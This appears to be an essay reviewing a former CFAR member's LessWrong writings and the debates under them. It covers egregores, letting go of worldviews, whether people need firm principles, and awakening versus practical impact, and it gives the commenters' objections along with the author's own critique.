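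The more unusual part of the explanation is about egregores. Unreal named three main ones:

- The global capitalist economy, which extracts resources without end and gets people to want things they don't need.
- A politics of class division, which feeds on everyone feeling persecuted. Unreal thought many rationalists had fallen for this one.
- Religion that grants power, including "scientism", in which scientists act as priests with special access to the sacred texts.

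Unreal thinks all three benefit when people feel powerless, worthless or apathetic. Unreal calls these feelings "malware", and thought CFAR had to start uninstalling them before it could talk to most people about AI. A movement that tries this may be tempted to serve an egregore itself, because people who do often become rich and respected by the egregore's standards. Unreal felt that one or more egregores had "significantly crippled" CFAR, partly because of CFAR's own cowardice, but declined to elaborate.

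Another commenter described how this could work without anything occult or any central planner. If a small group decides that academia is a wasteful trap, people who like academia will start to avoid the group, and people who dislike it will adopt the group as a political ally. Both reactions can pull the group away from its original purpose. A different commenter objected to Unreal's remark about persecution, saying that people may feel persecuted because somebody is persecuting them. Unreal replied that they meant a feeling of helplessness, which they said does no good even to people who really do have fewer rights.

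Salamon was glad to hear from someone else who had worked at CFAR, but thought Unreal had misjudged the purpose of her list. She too was looking for background conditions that would cause problems for anyone attempting the same thing, such as the difficulty of telling effective techniques from ineffective ones. She thought she and Unreal were working on the same puzzle and had made different guesses. Unreal agreed but said they weren't really writing out of an interest in solving it.

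Salamon's guesses are easier to act on than Unreal's account, since a future organisation could try to measure its techniques better. Unreal never says which egregore harmed CFAR or through what decisions. The best candidate may be the pull of donors' money, which Salamon described later and which sounds much like the temptation Unreal had in mind.

In the same thread, Unreal passed on an idea from a talk by their teacher at MAPLE, who put AI, culture, thoughts and emotions, and sense perception on a single spectrum. Each has a function, which need not be finding the truth. Sense perception, for instance, evolved because it helped animals survive and reproduce. So someone who wonders whether to trust an AI system's output has similar reasons to wonder about their culture and feelings. Unreal had come to treat feelings as a neglected source of data at CFAR, but was now asking why anyone should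 believe feelings.

### Sending people elsewhere

Unreal made a more practical proposal in the comments under *CFAR Takeaways* (Raemon, 2024), an interview with CFAR's co-founder Andrew Critch. Critch had been surprised by how little the people he taught seemed to want things. As an example, one instructor commented that they had once taught high-school students a technique that began with picking a goal, and almost all the students picked something like starting their homework earlier. The instructor was fairly sure that the students didn't want this, and that it was more like a phrase they felt some social loyalty to.

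In Unreal's view, rationality lacked a whole curriculum on "Eros", or true desire. They divided training into Eros, intelligence (where rationality belongs) and wisdom, by which they meant awakening. Unreal thought rationalists might do well to work on intelligence but had no advantage in the other two. Rationalists could introduce people to those and then send them elsewhere, instead of trying to do everything on their own terms. Unreal had learned Focusing and Circling in a similar way, first coming across them through CFAR and then taking courses from people outside the rationalist world.

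This is the most modest of Unreal's accounts of how the two kinds of training fit together, and I think the easiest to accept.

In Unreal's account, CFAR has a lasting role and nobody has to give up reasoning. Unreal added that they had gained more from learning to enter and leave different frames than from trying to fit everything into one. A commenter agreed but worried that teaching this badly could expose people to the dangers of searching unsound belief systems for useful parts.

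### The case against relying on views

In *a path out of insufficient views*, Unreal goes further and argues for letting go of frames altogether. Unreal says that when belief systems compete, the one best at gathering resources and getting people to cooperate wins, even if it isn't true. For example, Christians who agree about the Trinity or the Second Coming can declare themselves a unit, send out missionaries and put up buildings. More general systems can unite more people, so over time they tend to win. Unreal thinks Protestantism had this advantage over Catholicism, and that science has it too.

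This is a good reason not to treat success as proof of truth, but one of Unreal's own examples suggests that the two are related. Elsewhere Unreal writes that Catholicism could never have gathered the intelligence needed to invent a nuclear weapon, because its worldview was incompatible with science. A nuclear weapon works only if the physics behind it is roughly correct. Science, unlike a doctrine about the Trinity, coordinates people well partly because its findings are correct.

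Unreal next claims that no worldview can give the best answer in every circumstance, however much computing power is behind it. They think it is fine for most people to keep a worldview that works for them. But because AI is capable of destroying all life, they say, the answer has to be right every time.

Unreal then says that such answers won't come from System 1, System 2, or a cleverer combination of them. Some people look to System 2 for truth and others look to System 1, but Unreal thinks both groups trust a faculty because they identify with it, which is no evidence that it is reliable.

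The remaining step is to discard every fixed position, including the distinctions between map and territory and between self and world. Unreal calls the result wisdom, and reasons that a person with nothing to defend has less fear and less hope, so pain, pleasure, reward and punishment have less power to change their answers. Unreal describes someone who would answer differently when in pain or about to die as having a "compromised mind", and asks who could build an AI from a mind that is afraid of death. Unreal still sees a place for building models, but says truth must come first.

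Seen this way, CFAR was one stage in a series. Its duty to model the world replaced Unreal's earlier ethic of looking after one's own preferences, and was later replaced in turn. Unreal and their colleagues at CFAR had disagreed over whether Unreal was too attached to feelings or the colleagues were too attached to measurement; in this view, both sides were making the same mistake. CFAR still gets some credit for the willingness to experiment that led Unreal to a monastery.

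The series doesn't prove the general claim, though, because the next worldview Unreal tried might not have failed them as several others had. One commenter called the problem a "skill issue", and argued that a subject often looks hopelessly complex because people chose their concepts badly and never worked to discover better ones. Unreal could accept this if discovery meant dropping all assumptions, meeting reality directly and building concepts afterwards, but said that even those concepts would eventually fail.

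Another commenter, who thought Buddhism mostly unhelpful, gave a better argument for Unreal's conclusion than Unreal did. The commenter argued that people are part of the problems they are trying to solve. They care about themselves and one another, and they keep changing themselves, so no system they have will ever cover every question. This argument supports some humility about worldviews, but it doesn't show that a person without one would do better.

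### Do people need firm principles?

Ben Pace thought they do. He wrote that someone whose views change easily can't hold to anything under pressure, and that stronger adversaries or egregores will capture them. He also suspected that people who rely on explicit theory are more likely to become principled than people who are kind and intuitive but see little point in arguing about principles.

Unreal agreed that people need principles. Views are usually all that people have, Unreal said, so people should make good ones and use them. But people can abandon even robust principles in extreme circumstances, and Unreal thinks the path out of views is more reliable. They compared it to learning tennis. At first the correct stroke feels awkward and the player has to practise it deliberately. Later the player finds it easier and more natural than the old stroke, which was tense and crooked all along.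 In the same way, Unreal says, people who train their minds find that they want to be caring, courageous and honest, and no longer need to hold on to rules telling them to be.

The comparison with tennis makes the idea much clearer, but a tennis player can see whether the ball went in, and someone making an ethical decision has no such check. If a cruel or foolish decision came to feel effortless and natural, the feeling would give no sign that it was wrong, though a principle might.

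Pace complained instead that he couldn't tell what a person on this path was supposed to be approaching. Unreal kept saying that it was not a process, intuition, intelligence or a state of mind, and insisted that they were speaking more or less literally. Pace replied that being asked to repeat the claim back felt like answering a riddle, and that Unreal shouldn't talk to him as though he were a dense student. Unreal apologised for coming across that way and said they were blunt because they thought it more respectful.

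### Answers that take no time

Eli Tyre asked why a person couldn't use a worldview to work out the best answer to any question about what to do, to whatever finite precision they needed. He also asked how Unreal knew that this was impossible. Unreal said they knew from a mixture of practice, insight and "teachings I've received from someone who knows", and that readers could not infer it for themselves unless they were awakened. Unreal also said that a good enough answer won't do, and that the right answer has to take no time and involve no computation, because even a fraction of a second's delay is too late.

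Tyre thought this was either nonsensical or impossible. A visual signal takes 50 to 80 milliseconds to reach the visual cortex, and a person needs at least 150 to press a button in response. The only response that needs no computation is one that never varies, like a rock with "don't worry, be happy" painted on it. Unreal replied that the physical universe is a worldview too, and that anyone who holds on to it is already stuck. Once a person lets go of it, neurons and light can keep working as normal. Unreal added that talking would soon stop helping.

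Tyre then asked what was wrong with a delay of 200 milliseconds. The exchange ends without an answer, though Unreal's argument depends on one. Without the demand for instant and perfect answers, Unreal's claim is only that every worldview sometimes fails. Tyre could accept that and keep improving his own worldview.

### Is letting go of systems another system?

Some objections accept Unreal's criticism of belief systems and apply it to Buddhism. One commenter joked that the best trick would be to invent a belief system that denies being one, with a dogma that there is no dogma and leaders who deny that they lead. The joke ended, "So, basically... science." Unreal loved this and called science "the best cult", because it disguises itself as truth. The commenter then explained that the punchline had originally been Buddhism, but they changed it after noticing that the joke fitted science as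 well. They also pointed out that if you resolve to abandon every system as soon as you notice it, that resolution is itself a system, though a more abstract one.

Another reader liked the idea of regularly loosening one's concepts, but expected to form better ones afterwards. Unreal wanted to go further, arguing that concepts get in the way of seeing, as a video of a waterfall is a poor substitute for looking at the waterfall. Unreal thought concepts were useful only as stepping stones towards letting go of concepts. The reader gently guessed that letting go had itself become a fixed view for Unreal.

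Unreal answered that fixing on letting go is safer than fixing on anything else, because letting go will eventually let go of itself. They added that even this is not completely safe, since thinking of oneself as a process is one more fixed idea. The reply is coherent, and in it Unreal concedes that the practice functions as a fixed view for now. Only someone who had finished the practice could report whether it does let go of itself, and Unreal says they haven't finished.

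### Soup kitchens and awakening

The sharpest disagreement began when a reader considering founding a startup asked how to weigh practical impact against seeking enlightenment. Unreal said that "truly beneficial impact is only possible with Awakening". In Unreal's view, people needn't sit idle before they awaken, but until then they act on liking and disliking, which only creates bigger problems.

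A commenter replied that someone who spent ten years working in a soup kitchen without meditating would have helped feed hundreds or thousands of people, while someone who spent those years meditating would have had no impact. Awakening might help a person choose what to do, the commenter said, but the good comes from doing it. Unreal rejected this as a materialist, consequentialist worldview that had caused massive suffering. The commenter answered that the deluded worldview was the one in which letting people starve is as beneficial as feeding them.

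Unreal hadn't said that the two were equally beneficial, but they didn't explain what was wrong with the example either. Naming the worldview behind an objection doesn't answer the objection, and a meal feeds a hungry person just as well if the cook is deluded. Unreal's position is also hard to reconcile with their defence of religious institutions in another thread. There they cited humanitarian aid around the world as evidence of a clearer moral sense, but most of the people who deliver that aid are presumably not awakened.

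In a later review of their own essay, Unreal wrote that they thought LessWrong was "stuck in looped ways of being and thinking." They described the essay as an attempt to offer a small way out, though probably not a very effective one. They admitted they weren't very good at reaching LessWrong readers on their own terms, and wondered whether fiction might work better.
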